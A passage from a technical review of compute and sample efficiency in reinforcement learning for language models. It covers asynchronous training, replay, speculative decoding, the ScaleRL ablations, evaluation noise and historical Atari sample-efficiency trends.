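A limit of two steps increases throughput 2.8-fold. Removing the limit raises that only to 3.1-fold and lowers the score by five points, even with the modified rule, so there is little reason to use very old data in a system like this one. The exact threshold is uncertain because the uncorrected scores are erratic, with a limit of 4 doing worse than a limit of 16.

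Developers of large models have kept their staleness limits low. *Motif 3* (2026) describes production runs that limited staleness to one step and token ratios to between 0.2 and 5. In Meituan's tests, learning was moderately slower with a limit of three than with a limit of one. Khatri and colleagues varied staleness in larger runs.

Better corrections can let training use older data. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data up to ten steps old. Although they capped the ratios, the effective sample size collapsed, and then accuracy did too. Their method, VCPO, reduces the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, so a fall to a quarter halves the size of the update. It also uses a baseline chosen to make the gradient less noisy. With both changes, training stayed stable on data up to 128 steps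 old. The largest practical gain came at a lag of only two steps, where VCPO matched the best synchronous accuracy on maths problems with tool use in 42 hours instead of 105.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went further, making 1,024 updates before generating new rollouts. GRPO's usual clipping excluded so many tokens that accuracy levelled off early. Looser clipping restored fast learning, but training later collapsed. They traced the collapse to wrong attempts containing a token that was less than a ten-thousandth as probable under the current model as under the old model that wrote it. The tokens after it still affected the update, even though they belonged to a solution the current model would almost never write.

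Removing only the unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but removing the text after them did. Tian and colleagues' final method, which discards the whole attempt, matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average. These results agree with the DPPO experiments, in which a few updates on wrong attempts caused most of the instability.

Other results suggest that staleness can hurt at much lower levels. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. But in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), GRPO remained stable with 16 updates on the Countdown puzzle. The tasks, models and learning rates all differ, and a "step" is one update in some papers and several in others. Gholipour and colleagues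 found no study that compared two asynchronous methods at the same lag.

### Using rollouts more than once

Tian and colleagues' method makes more updates per batch without reusing data. Each update takes a different part of the batch, so the model needs as many rollouts as before. The saving comes from generating rollouts in large batches and switching less often between generation and training.

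Training on the same rollout more than once reduces the amount of generation. If half of every batch came from earlier steps, the operations per parameter per token would fall from 8 to 7, a factor of 1.14. If generation takes 70% of the time, halving it would make the run 1.54 times as fast. Both figures assume that the model learns as much from an old rollout as from a new one.

That assumption is most plausible for rare successes, which take so many attempts to find that using them for only one update is wasteful. Gholipour and colleagues describe two methods that keep old attempts in a replay buffer:

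- POPO replaces groups with uniform results with more useful groups from the buffer. It matched methods that generate extra rollouts while using about 30% as many. As with MoPPS, the saving over plain GRPO is probably smaller.
- Rollout Replay excludes attempts more than ten steps old and always includes fresh ones. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.35 points with the same number of new rollouts.

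Old attempts soon stop being useful for training. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a few updates can change a token's probability drastically, so a buffer that favours attempts which were once informative may keep replaying them after they have become useless or harmful.

Developers can also add solutions from outside the model. LUFFY, a method described in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), includes them with the model's own attempts when it calculates advantages. Suppose all eight of a model's attempts fail. Adding one correct solution raises the average reward to 1/9, so the solution gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failure gets −0.11, before any division by the standard deviation. Without the added solution, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.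 LUFFY also adjusts the importance ratios to discourage superficial imitation. Like distillation, it needs a person or system that can already solve the problem.

### Cheaper generation

The simplest way to avoid waiting for long rollouts is to pause them. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 limited how much of a rollout it generated in each step, saved the unfinished text, and resumed it later. This made it practical to train with contexts of 128,000 tokens. APRIL starts more rollouts than it needs, trains once enough have finished, and continues the rest in later steps. This raised average throughput by 22.5% for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Pausing does not reduce the number of tokens in a rollout, and the system may have to process the earlier text again when it resumes.

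Speculative decoding speeds up generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass. If the draft model assigns a token probability p and the policy assigns it q, the policy accepts the token with probability min(1, q/p). After a rejection, it samples a replacement from a distribution that corrects for the difference. As *SPEC-RL* (2025) explains, the output follows exactly the same distribution as ordinary generation, so in principle the method does not affect what the model learns.

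If the policy accepts each token with a probability of 80% and the draft proposes four at a time, each pass produces 3.4 tokens on average. The policy processes five positions per pass, so it performs about 1.5 times as many operations per token as it would without drafting, and drafting itself adds more. The method still saves time because chips often have spare arithmetic capacity during generation, especially when only a few long rollouts remain.

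Reported gains in generation speed are close to 2x. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured 1.8 times the generation throughput for an 8-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's NeMo-RL software. Using a simulator, they projected a speedup of up to 2.5x for the whole run at 235 billion parameters, with asynchronous training included. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports speedups of about 2x for generation and 1.7x for the whole pipeline in large training runs, which imply that generation had been taking about 82% of the time.

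Drafts must keep up with a policy that changes at every update. Some systems, such as the one in *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025), continually retrain the draft model during RL. SPEC-RL uses the model's previous rollouts on the same problem as drafts. *BubbleSpec* (2026) produces drafts on chips that are waiting for others to finish, which works only while there is idle time.

Lower numerical precision makes each operation faster. Moving from BF16 to the 8-bit format FP8 can at best double generation speed. But it widens the mismatch between the generating and training programs, so *FP8-RL* (2026) strongly recommends an importance-ratio correction. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that using FP8 in both programs narrows this mismatch, but other sources of instability remain.

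Generating fewer tokens saves the most compute when it works. DeepScaleR, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, began with a limit of 8,000 tokens per rollout and raised it to 16,000 and then 24,000. The run took about 3,800 A100 chip-hours and improved the score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%. The project estimated that training at full length throughout would have taken 70,000 chip-hours, so the 18-fold saving is an estimate rather than a measured result.

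ESPO stops individual rollouts when they seem likely to fail. This cut tokens by more than 20% and gave a score of 46.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.4% from stopping the same share of rollouts at random. Its rate of stopping rollouts that would have succeeded was 2.7%. Early stopping is riskier for agents, whose success may depend on one of their last actions.

### Operations, chip-hours and elapsed time

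These methods save different things. The table assumes that the model learns equally well from each rollout:

| Change | Arithmetic operations | Chip-hours | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous training | About the same | Fewer | Less |
| Speculative decoding | More | Fewer | Less |
| Lower precision | Same number, each cheaper | Fewer | Less |
| Replay | Fewer | Fewer | Less |
| Early stopping and length limits | Fewer | Fewer | Less |
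| More chips | About the same | Same or more | Less |

Asynchronous training lets a developer fit more FLOP into the same chip-hours, but it does not improve the result from each FLOP. Doubling the speed therefore extends RL scaling by as much as six months of compute growth at 4x a year if the budget is in chip-hours, but not at all if it is in FLOP. Counting the extra FLOP as compute growth and the speed-up as an algorithmic gain would count the same improvement twice.

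Few studies measure enough to determine the overall saving. Of the 80 methods in Gholipour and colleagues' survey, 50 have only a faster system reported, 17 have only a reduction in the rollouts needed for learning, 12 have both, and one has no figure. Both measurements are needed because a system that doubles throughput but needs 30% more rollouts to reach the same accuracy gets there only 1.54 times as fast.

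### Why ending idle time is a one-off gain

If chips are idle for a share u of the time, eliminating all of that idle time makes a run at most 1/(1 − u) times as fast. *ReFlow* measured an idle share of 60%, which gives a limit of 2.5x, equivalent to eight months of compute growth at 4x a year. Meituan has used DORA by default since 2025, and DeepSeek now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its RL tasks, so both have probably made most of this gain already. Longer agent tasks would increase idle time in a synchronous system. Asynchronous training avoids that increase, but it does not speed up chips that are already busy.

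Smaller improvements are still possible. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) shortened training steps by 21% to 22% on long reasoning tasks, with similar or higher final reward, by moving unfinished rollouts between chips and stopping some once their group had enough completed attempts. But scheduling, pausing and speculative decoding all reduce the time lost to the longest rollouts, so their gains overlap. In TailSieve, a system the survey covers, sending long rollouts to separate chips gave a 1.67x speedup, and adding speculative decoding raised the total to 2.59x. Few other studies measure how much one method adds to another.

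Adding chips also eventually runs into the staleness limit. If a long rollout takes 17 minutes to generate and the model updates once a minute, the rollout's first tokens are about 17 updates old when it finishes. If training becomes twice as fast but generation doesn't, they are about 34 updates old.

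## Large-scale ablations and replications: do small-scale gains hold?

Most of the gains described so far come from single runs of a few hundred or a few thousand chip-hours. A developer with a much larger budget needs to know which of them hold with longer training, a better baseline or a repeat of the experiment, and many hold only in part. In the largest public study, several changes that raised the performance ceiling of a basic recipe hardly affected the ceiling once the other improvements were in place, though they still made training modestly more efficient. Audits of smaller experiments have found that some gains shrink when someone else repeats the evaluation, and that some techniques help one model but harm another.

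### The ScaleRL study

Khatri and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to study how RL methods behave as compute grows. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 maths problems and kept another 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate on the test problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the saturating curve to these pass rates.

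They began with a baseline close to GRPO but with DAPO's looser upper clipping, and changed one design choice at a time. They limited these runs to 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours each because some versions became unstable beyond that. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Finally, they trained for up to 100,000 chip-hours with larger batches, longer outputs and a larger model.

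ScaleRL contains no new algorithm. Its main parts are:

- asynchronous generation in the style of PipelineRL, with the trainers at most eight updates ahead of the generators
- the CISPO update rule
- 32-bit precision in the model's output layer
- advantages divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, where GRPO uses that of each group
- a filter that drops groups with uniform results, and a rule that retires problems once their pass rate reaches 90%
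- a phrase that interrupts very long reasoning and tells the model to answer.

Three independent runs of this recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. They then trained for another 50,000 chip-hours, and the results closely followed the forecast. A power law fitted to the same early data implied that the model would eventually solve every problem.

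The test was easier than the number of hours suggests. According to the published fit, the model had achieved 93% of its available gain by 50,000 chip-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, so the forecast covered only about two points of pass rate. The result shows that training stayed stable and levelled off where the curve predicted. Forecasting the same ceiling from the first 5,000 chip-hours, when the model had achieved about a fifth of the gain, would be far harder.

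### Slow starts and higher ceilings

Some of the best settings for a long run look poor in a short one. The first three columns of figures below are Khatri and colleagues' fitted values, and the last is a calculation from them:

| Run | Ceiling | Chip-hours to half of the gain | Exponent (B) | Share of gain made by 4,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 70% |
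| Batches of 2,048 rollouts instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 15% |
| Outputs of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 12% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 48% |

A researcher who stopped at 4,000 chip-hours would reject both the larger batches and the longer outputs. If the model's starting pass rate was between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted curves imply that these runs overtook the standard run only after roughly 30,000 to 45,000 chip-hours. Their ceilings are 0.035 higher than the standard run's, which is more than the error margin.

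Small batches also stopped improving on separate benchmarks such as AIME while the pass rate on the 1,000 test problems was still rising. Larger batches did better on these benchmarks throughout, although entropy fell at almost the same rate per step in both runs. Entropy alone therefore does not predict which run will do better.

Varying the number of attempts per problem between 8 and 32, with the total batch size fixed, made little difference. This is consistent with the finding in *IsoCompute Playbook* that large runs need more attempts per problem, because most of the benefit there came from using many more attempts, up to 512 per problem.

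Instability also changed the ranking of methods. The GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 chip-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit. At the standard batch size, training usually became unstable once the limit cut off 10% to 15% of rollouts. With ScaleRL, the limit cut off less than 5% of rollouts for most of training.

### Adding a change and removing it

The results of the two sets of smaller runs seem to conflict on what determines the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues changed the baseline one choice at a time, using 32-bit precision in the output layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, more than four times the error margin. Replacing DAPO's update rule with CISPO or GSPO also raised it substantially, and dropping groups with uniform results and retiring easy problems raised it too. But when they removed components from the full recipe one at a time, every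 version had a ceiling within 0.02 of the others, and the versions differed mostly in how quickly they approached it.

Much of this is because the components overlap. The precision fix alone raised the baseline's ceiling to 0.61, the same as that of the full ScaleRL recipe. The fix makes the importance ratios more accurate, and CISPO is less sensitive to errors in those ratios because it never removes a token's gradient. A recipe with either one may therefore need the other much less. Removing both together would test this, but Khatri and colleagues removed only one component at a time.

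Tuning explains some of the rest. DAPO's ceiling rose and then fell as they loosened its upper clipping limit, while CISPO gave similar results across a wide range of settings. They acknowledge that a carefully tuned DAPO can reach a similar ceiling. GSPO worked only after they widened its clipping limits to at least ten times the scale Alibaba had used. Some GSPO runs still diverged, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not help on the larger mixture-of-experts model, the kind of model Alibaba had designed GSPO to stabilise.

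The fits to the short runs are also weaker evidence. Khatri and colleagues left out the first 1,500 chip-hours, so a run of 4,000 chip-hours provides only about 17 measurements to fit the curve. An unstable run can also flatten early, which results in a low fitted ceiling. They trained the more stable versions longer, up to about 7,000 chip-hours with CISPO. But the margin of 0.02 comes from the stable final recipe, so it may be too narrow for the early experiments.

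That margin can also hide small effects. The results do not rule out that seven changes each raised the ceiling by 0.01, which would total seven points even though removing any one of them would make no detectable difference. But a developer who already uses CISPO on a similar model should expect almost no gain from the precision fix alone, although it added nine points to the unstable baseline.

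### What the efficiency gain is worth

In the full recipe, the fitted exponent was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO, after Khatri and colleagues set both ceilings to the same value. The exponents allow a rough calculation of how much compute CISPO saves at a fixed pass rate. A run needs (f/(1 − f))^(1/B) times its midpoint compute to make a fraction f of the available gain. Assuming that both runs reached their midpoint at the same compute:

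| Share of available gain | Compute needed with DAPO, relative to CISPO | Equivalent compute growth at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.10x | 0.8 months |
| 90% | 1.16x | 1.3 months |
| 95% | 1.22x | 1.7 months |
| 99% | 1.36x | 2.7 months |

These savings are well below the factor of two that MiniMax reported when it compared CISPO with DAPO. A smaller saving is plausible because ScaleRL's other parts already remove some of the faults that CISPO would otherwise correct. The calculation would understate the saving if DAPO also reached its midpoint later. The exponents are also uncertain, since ScaleRL's is 1.92 in one fit and 2.01 in another that sets the ceiling differently. That difference is more than a third of the gap between the two update rules' exponents.

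The compute saving looks far larger when ScaleRL is compared with the early baseline. With a starting pass rate between 0.2 and 0.4, ScaleRL's fitted curve passes the baseline's ceiling of 0.52 after roughly 3,000 to 5,000 chip-hours. No amount of compute would take the baseline above that score, but developers can gain from fixing it only once.

Part of the efficiency gain comes from better hardware use. PipelineRL reached about the same performance ceiling as a conventional system much sooner, largely because its chips were idle less. Most of this speedup would therefore disappear in a comparison at equal FLOP.

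### A better base model makes RL more efficient

Changing the base model helped more than most changes to the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute, a reduction equivalent to over 15 months of growth in RL compute at 4x a year. This comparison excludes the extra compute used to pre-train the larger model, so total compute may not have been lower.

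Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied model size more systematically. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 50,000 maths problems, and ran each configuration three times. For a model with N parameters, they fitted the error rate L on unseen problems with

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

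Here C is RL compute, E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) measures how quickly the model learns. As model size N grows, k approaches a maximum, K. At N = N₀, k is half of K, at 2N₀ it is two thirds, and at 8N₀ it is 89%.

Small differences in k have a large effect on the compute needed. Reducing the error rate by a fifth takes 87 times as much compute if k is 0.05, but nine times as much if k is 0.1.

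Larger models learned more from each problem at every size tested. For a fixed amount of compute, larger models also did better up to 32 billion parameters. Beyond that, the benefit of size began to level off, and the 32-billion-parameter model at first beat the 72-billion-parameter one because a smaller model can take more training steps with the same compute.

Tan and colleagues also found that training repeatedly on a small set of problems worked nearly as well as using more problems for the same number of steps. The model made new attempts each time rather than reusing old rollouts. Developers with few problems might therefore be able to keep training on them for longer than expected, though *IsoCompute Playbook* found overfitting with 500 problems and very large groups.

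Unlike Khatri and colleagues' curve, the formula has no limit that keeps error above zero, so extrapolating it far is unsafe. The model's answers also averaged only about 700 to 1,400 tokens, a small fraction of the length current reasoning models produce.

Factors other than size also make a base model better for RL. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that pre-training loss predicted a model's score after a large amount of RL more accurately than its score before RL. A developer who judges base models only by their initial scores may therefore choose one that learns less.

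### Techniques that work for some models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested common techniques separately in one software framework. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both in their pre-trained form (base models) and after further training by Alibaba, on easy, medium and hard maths problems. Many of the effects depended on the starting model or the data:

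- A looser upper clipping limit improved the further-trained models but made little difference to the base models, and sometimes harmed them.
- Giving every token equal weight helped the 8-billion-parameter base model. The further-trained version usually did better when each rollout had equal weight.
- Leaving overlong answers out of training helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens but did little with a limit of 20,000.
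- Dividing advantages by the standard deviation destabilised training on easy problems and had little effect on hard ones.

Even the best upper clipping limit changed with model size. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving as the limit rose from 1.20 to 1.32, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 1.28. A developer who tuned the limit on the smaller model would choose the wrong value for the larger one.

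Liu and colleagues then added two of the techniques, token-level averaging and dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation, to a version of PPO with ordinary clipping and no value network. This beat GRPO and DAPO on average across six maths benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, found that the three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well on their 8-billion-parameter model.

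Replications on other model families are particularly useful because so many of the original experiments used Qwen. In a study of how RL affects reasoning, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tasks outside maths and coding, one model improved and the other got worse. On BoxNet, a planning task, RL raised Qwen's single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9%. It lowered Gemma's single-attempt accuracy, although Gemma solved more of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts.

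*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering about 240 small training runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored highest on GSM8K, with 58.0%. SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, scored lowest at that size among the methods that train on answers collected in advance, but it scored highest at 7 billion parameters. Li did not run GRPO at the two larger sizes, so the reversal concerns only methods that train on answers collected in advance.

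Formatting also affected the scores. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking but 62.9% when the marker accepted answers in other formats. At 1.5 billion parameters, five of the methods, including GRPO and SimPO, differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on the harder MATH benchmark. CISPO scored 5.2% on GSM8K, far below the untrained model's 31.2%. Given CISPO's results in ScaleRL, the cause is more likely the implementation or settings than the method itself.

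### How much a simple recipe achieves

Plain GRPO might catch up with more complicated methods if it is trained for longer. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two 1.5-billion-parameter models. It used a standard GRPO implementation with looser upper clipping and no KL penalty, and kept every setting fixed. Each model took about 15 days to train on 32 A800 chips, or roughly 11,500 chip-hours.

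Both models improved steadily for thousands of steps. The first averaged 54.9% on nine maths benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for the second version of Nvidia's ProRL, which started from the same model and went through nine training stages. The second model averaged 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for QuestA, a method that uses partial solutions as hints. Two common improvements, a length penalty and a more lenient answer checker, each made the results worse.

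JustRL reports that its recipe needed at most half as much compute as ProRL or QuestA. Most of that difference comes from the paper's assumption that discarding groups with uniform results doubled the number of rollouts ProRL and QuestA needed. Without the doubling, JustRL's token budget is about equal to ProRL's and 14% below QuestA's. The budgets also count the maximum length of each rollout rather than the tokens actually generated.

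The comparison with ProRL favours JustRL in another way, because all nine benchmarks test maths, while ProRL also trained on code, science and logic puzzles. The comparison is still strong evidence that the extra stages brought little benefit in maths for models of this size. A new method should therefore outperform a simple recipe given as much training.

### Noise in tests and training runs

A gain can also come from chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate the answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in single-attempt accuracy. Scores varied most on AIME 2024. Running the same evaluation on different hardware changed one model's score by up to 8 points.

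Sampling noise alone can explain much of this. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of the 30 AIME problems, its score on one pass has a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Averaging 32 attempts at each problem reduces that to 1.5 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models under uniform conditions. Most of the models trained with RL from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no significant improvement over it. DeepScaleR was the clearest exception, but its gain on AIME 2024 was smaller than first reported. Its developers had reported a rise from 28.8% to 43.1%, while the re-evaluation found a rise from 28.7% to 37.0%, and He and colleagues found one from 29.9% to 40.2%.

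RL on base models produced larger and more reliable gains, but not on every test. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Liu, Chen and colleagues had trained with Dr. GRPO scored 79.4% on MATH-500, up from 64.3% for its base model, and 28.0% on AIME 2024, up from 20.7%. On AIME 2025 it scored 8.8%, compared with 8.7% for the base model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that RL brought only modest gains and still lacked reliable recipes. Longer runs have since weakened that conclusion. JustRL raised the same distilled model's score from 29.9% to 52.6% on AIME 2024 and from 22.4% to 38.8% on AIME 2025, far more than evaluation noise can explain. Their criticism still applies to claims that one RL method beats another by two or three points.

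Differences between training runs are more expensive to deal with, because each new seed requires another run. Several 2026 papers report them:

- In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of GRPO scored between 24.2% and 26.5% on AIME 2024. Their averages on six benchmarks were closer together, from 49.5% to 50.2%.
- *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares its method with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gain on AIME 2024 was 1.2 points with one ordering of the data and 7.9 with another.
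- *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports that its method beat GRPO on single attempts with one seed and lost with two. It led on pass@256 with all three, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, but the main experiment used the seed with the largest lead.
- *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) reports a more convincing gain. Its method reached 61.7%, compared with 56.2% for a tuned version of GRPO, and the worst of its five runs beat the best of GRPO's five. But GRPO had only 16 rollouts per update, far fewer than in most large runs.

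If the standard deviation between runs is 1.2 points, as it was for GRPO on AIME in the first of these papers, researchers need about six runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. If it is 5 points, they need 98. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the number of runs needed, because the averages vary less than individual scores.

Researchers who trained game-playing systems had the same problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that comparing average scores from five runs per game could make a useless change look beneficial more than half the time. When they accounted for the uncertainty, several well-known improvements on a standard set of Atari games disappeared or reversed.

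### Agent tasks and frontier scale

There is less evidence for agents that work over many turns. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compares plain policy gradients, PPO and GRPO on search agents built from Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, with the other training settings fixed. GRPO was unstable. The paper attributes this to large differences between the attempts in a group, which make the average reward a noisy baseline. The 3-billion-parameter agents made only one search per question under every algorithm, so at that size the comparison provides little evidence about long tasks.

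Small test sets can mislead here too. *What Broke & Why* describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 samples to 500. Agent rollouts take longer than single answers, so it is tempting to run fewer of them.

Khatri and colleagues leave agent tasks, multi-turn training and denser rewards to future work. Their joint run on maths and code suggests that a curve from one field may not apply to another. The fitted exponent was 2.05 for maths and 1.09 for code, so reaching 90% of the available gain took about three times the midpoint compute in maths and more than seven times in code. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy of such forecasts varied with the training mix and the type of test.

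Even the longest ScaleRL run was small by frontier standards. A GB200 chip can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the run's 100,000 chip-hours amount to less than 9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is comparable to the estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL stage, while the high estimate for Grok 4's is nearly 300 times larger. Public experiments therefore do not show whether, at Grok 4's scale, CISPO keeps its advantage, larger batches still raise the performance ceiling, or new kinds of instability appear.

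Repeating runs would take a lot of compute even at ScaleRL's scale. Comparing two methods with six runs per method, at 100,000 chip-hours per run, would take 1.2 million chip-hours, about three times what the entire study used.

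## The historical record: sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning

The public record of large RL experiments on language models covers only about two years. Researchers have spent much longer improving deep RL (RL with neural networks) on video games, board games and simulated robots. A forecaster can treat this older work as a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to a new one to suggest how it will turn out. The methods are closely related, since PPO was a standard algorithm for simulated robots before developers applied it to language models. The older field also kept some benchmarks unchanged for years, which makes progress easier to measure.

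On Atari video games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months between 2015 and 2020. But researchers often saved samples by doing more computation on each one, so compute efficiency probably improved more slowly. The few direct measurements of compute savings come from individual projects.

### Doubling times on Atari and simulated robots

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score. A sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of a game. Dorner read S off the training curves in published papers rather than rerunning the algorithms, then fitted an exponential curve to the best efficiency achieved by each publication date.

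The study covered 57 Atari games and two sets of simulated robot tasks. In one set, the algorithm receives the robot's exact state, such as the positions of its joints. In the other it sees only images. The last column converts the doubling times into yearly gains:

| Task | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 10 to 18 months | 1.6x to 2.3x |
| Robots, exact state | 5 to 24 months (average 11) | 1.4x to 5.3x |
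| Robots, images | 4 to 9 months (average 5) | 2.5x to 8x |

The range for Atari depends on the target score. Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, DeepMind's original Atari agent, and every 18 months when it was the score of C51, a stronger agent from 2017. If the compute efficiency of RL on language models improved 1.6x to 2.3x a year while compute grew 4x a year, effective compute would grow tenfold every 12 to 15 months. With compute growth alone, the same increase would take 20 months.

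Sample efficiency on Atari hardly improved in 2016, then rose quickly after researchers began training agents to predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average. The record set in 2018 still stood in 2020. Dorner also found that the best Atari scores rose about twice as fast with no limit on frames as with a limit of 200 million per game. Roughly half of the progress in scores therefore came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per sample.

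Some of the gain in sample efficiency came simply from researchers paying attention to it. They made Rainbow, an agent from 2017, more than ten times as sample-efficient in short training runs by changing its settings, mainly to update its network more often. Such tuning can produce a gain like this only once per algorithm. Dorner also pointed out that the trends cannot continue for long, because extrapolating one of them implied that a simulated robot would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

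### Two hours of play

Much of the later record comes from Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 steps, or 111 minutes of play, in each of 26 games. The human tester had about as much practice. The first method, SimPLe, learned to predict how a game would respond and trained its policy on those predictions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) reports that SimPLe outperformed Rainbow and PPO even when those methods had twice as much play.

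Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, compared seven later agents on one scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human tester. The score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs:

| Agent | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DER (2019) | Rainbow with new settings and more frequent updates | 0.18 |
| DrQ (2020) | Training on altered copies of the screen images | 0.28 |
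| SPR (2020) | Learning to predict its own future internal representations | 0.34 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Planning ahead with a learned model of the game | 1.02 |
| IRIS (2023) | Training inside a transformer that simulates the game | 0.50 |
| SR-SPR (2023) | Resetting parts of the network, to allow many more updates | 0.63 |
| BBF (2023) | A much larger network, with changes that make it trainable | 1.05 |

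EfficientZero was the largest single advance. According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), it was the first agent to beat the human tester on both the mean and the median score after two hours of play, although it outscored the tester on only 14 of the 26 games. Like SPR, it learned to predict its own internal representations, which gives the network something to learn from when rewards are rare.

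BBF reached a similar score without planning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks BBF's larger network as the most important change, followed by more updates per step and periodic resets. The larger network helped only in combination with other changes. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged SR-SPR's network, its score collapsed, whereas BBF kept improving until its layers were four times as wide. In ScaleRL, by contrast, Khatri and colleagues found that one improvement often made another unnecessary.

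BBF reached human-level play with a fifth of the samples SR-SPR needed. But such gains can depend on how long training lasts. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained SPR, SR-SPR and BBF ten times longer, SR-SPR lost its lead over SPR, while BBF stayed well ahead of both.

Since 2023, progress on the benchmark seems to have slowed. BBF's mean score was 2.25. *Simulus* (2025) reports a mean of 1.65 for an agent that trains inside a learned simulation, up from 1.46 for an earlier agent of this kind. Two agents in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 17 and 18 on the game Breakout, where BBF had scored 371, although one matched BBF on another game, Alien. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) still used BBF as its baseline. The newer agents may still benefit from BBF's techniques. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), which introduces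 another agent with a learned simulation, describes BBF's resets and gradually changing settings as independent of its own methods, so researchers could probably combine them.

### Fewer samples, more computation

An agent can learn more from each sample by replaying it in more updates, using a larger network or planning before it acts, all of which take more computation. A comparison of BBF with DQN shows how much of a saving in samples can disappear. Both versions of BBF below roughly match DQN's final score on 55 Atari games:

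| Agent | Steps of play | Updates per step | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 50 million | 0.25 | 12.5 million |
| BBF, fewer updates | under 200,000 | 2 | under 400,000 |
| BBF, more updates | 100,000 | 8 | 800,000 |

The second version of BBF uses 500 times fewer samples than DQN, but only 16 times fewer updates. Each update also takes more arithmetic, because BBF's layers are four times as wide, which multiplies the operations in most layers by about 16. So if the batches are the same size, BBF saves little or no arithmetic. The two BBF rows show the same trade-off within one algorithm, since halving the amount of play takes about twice as many updates.

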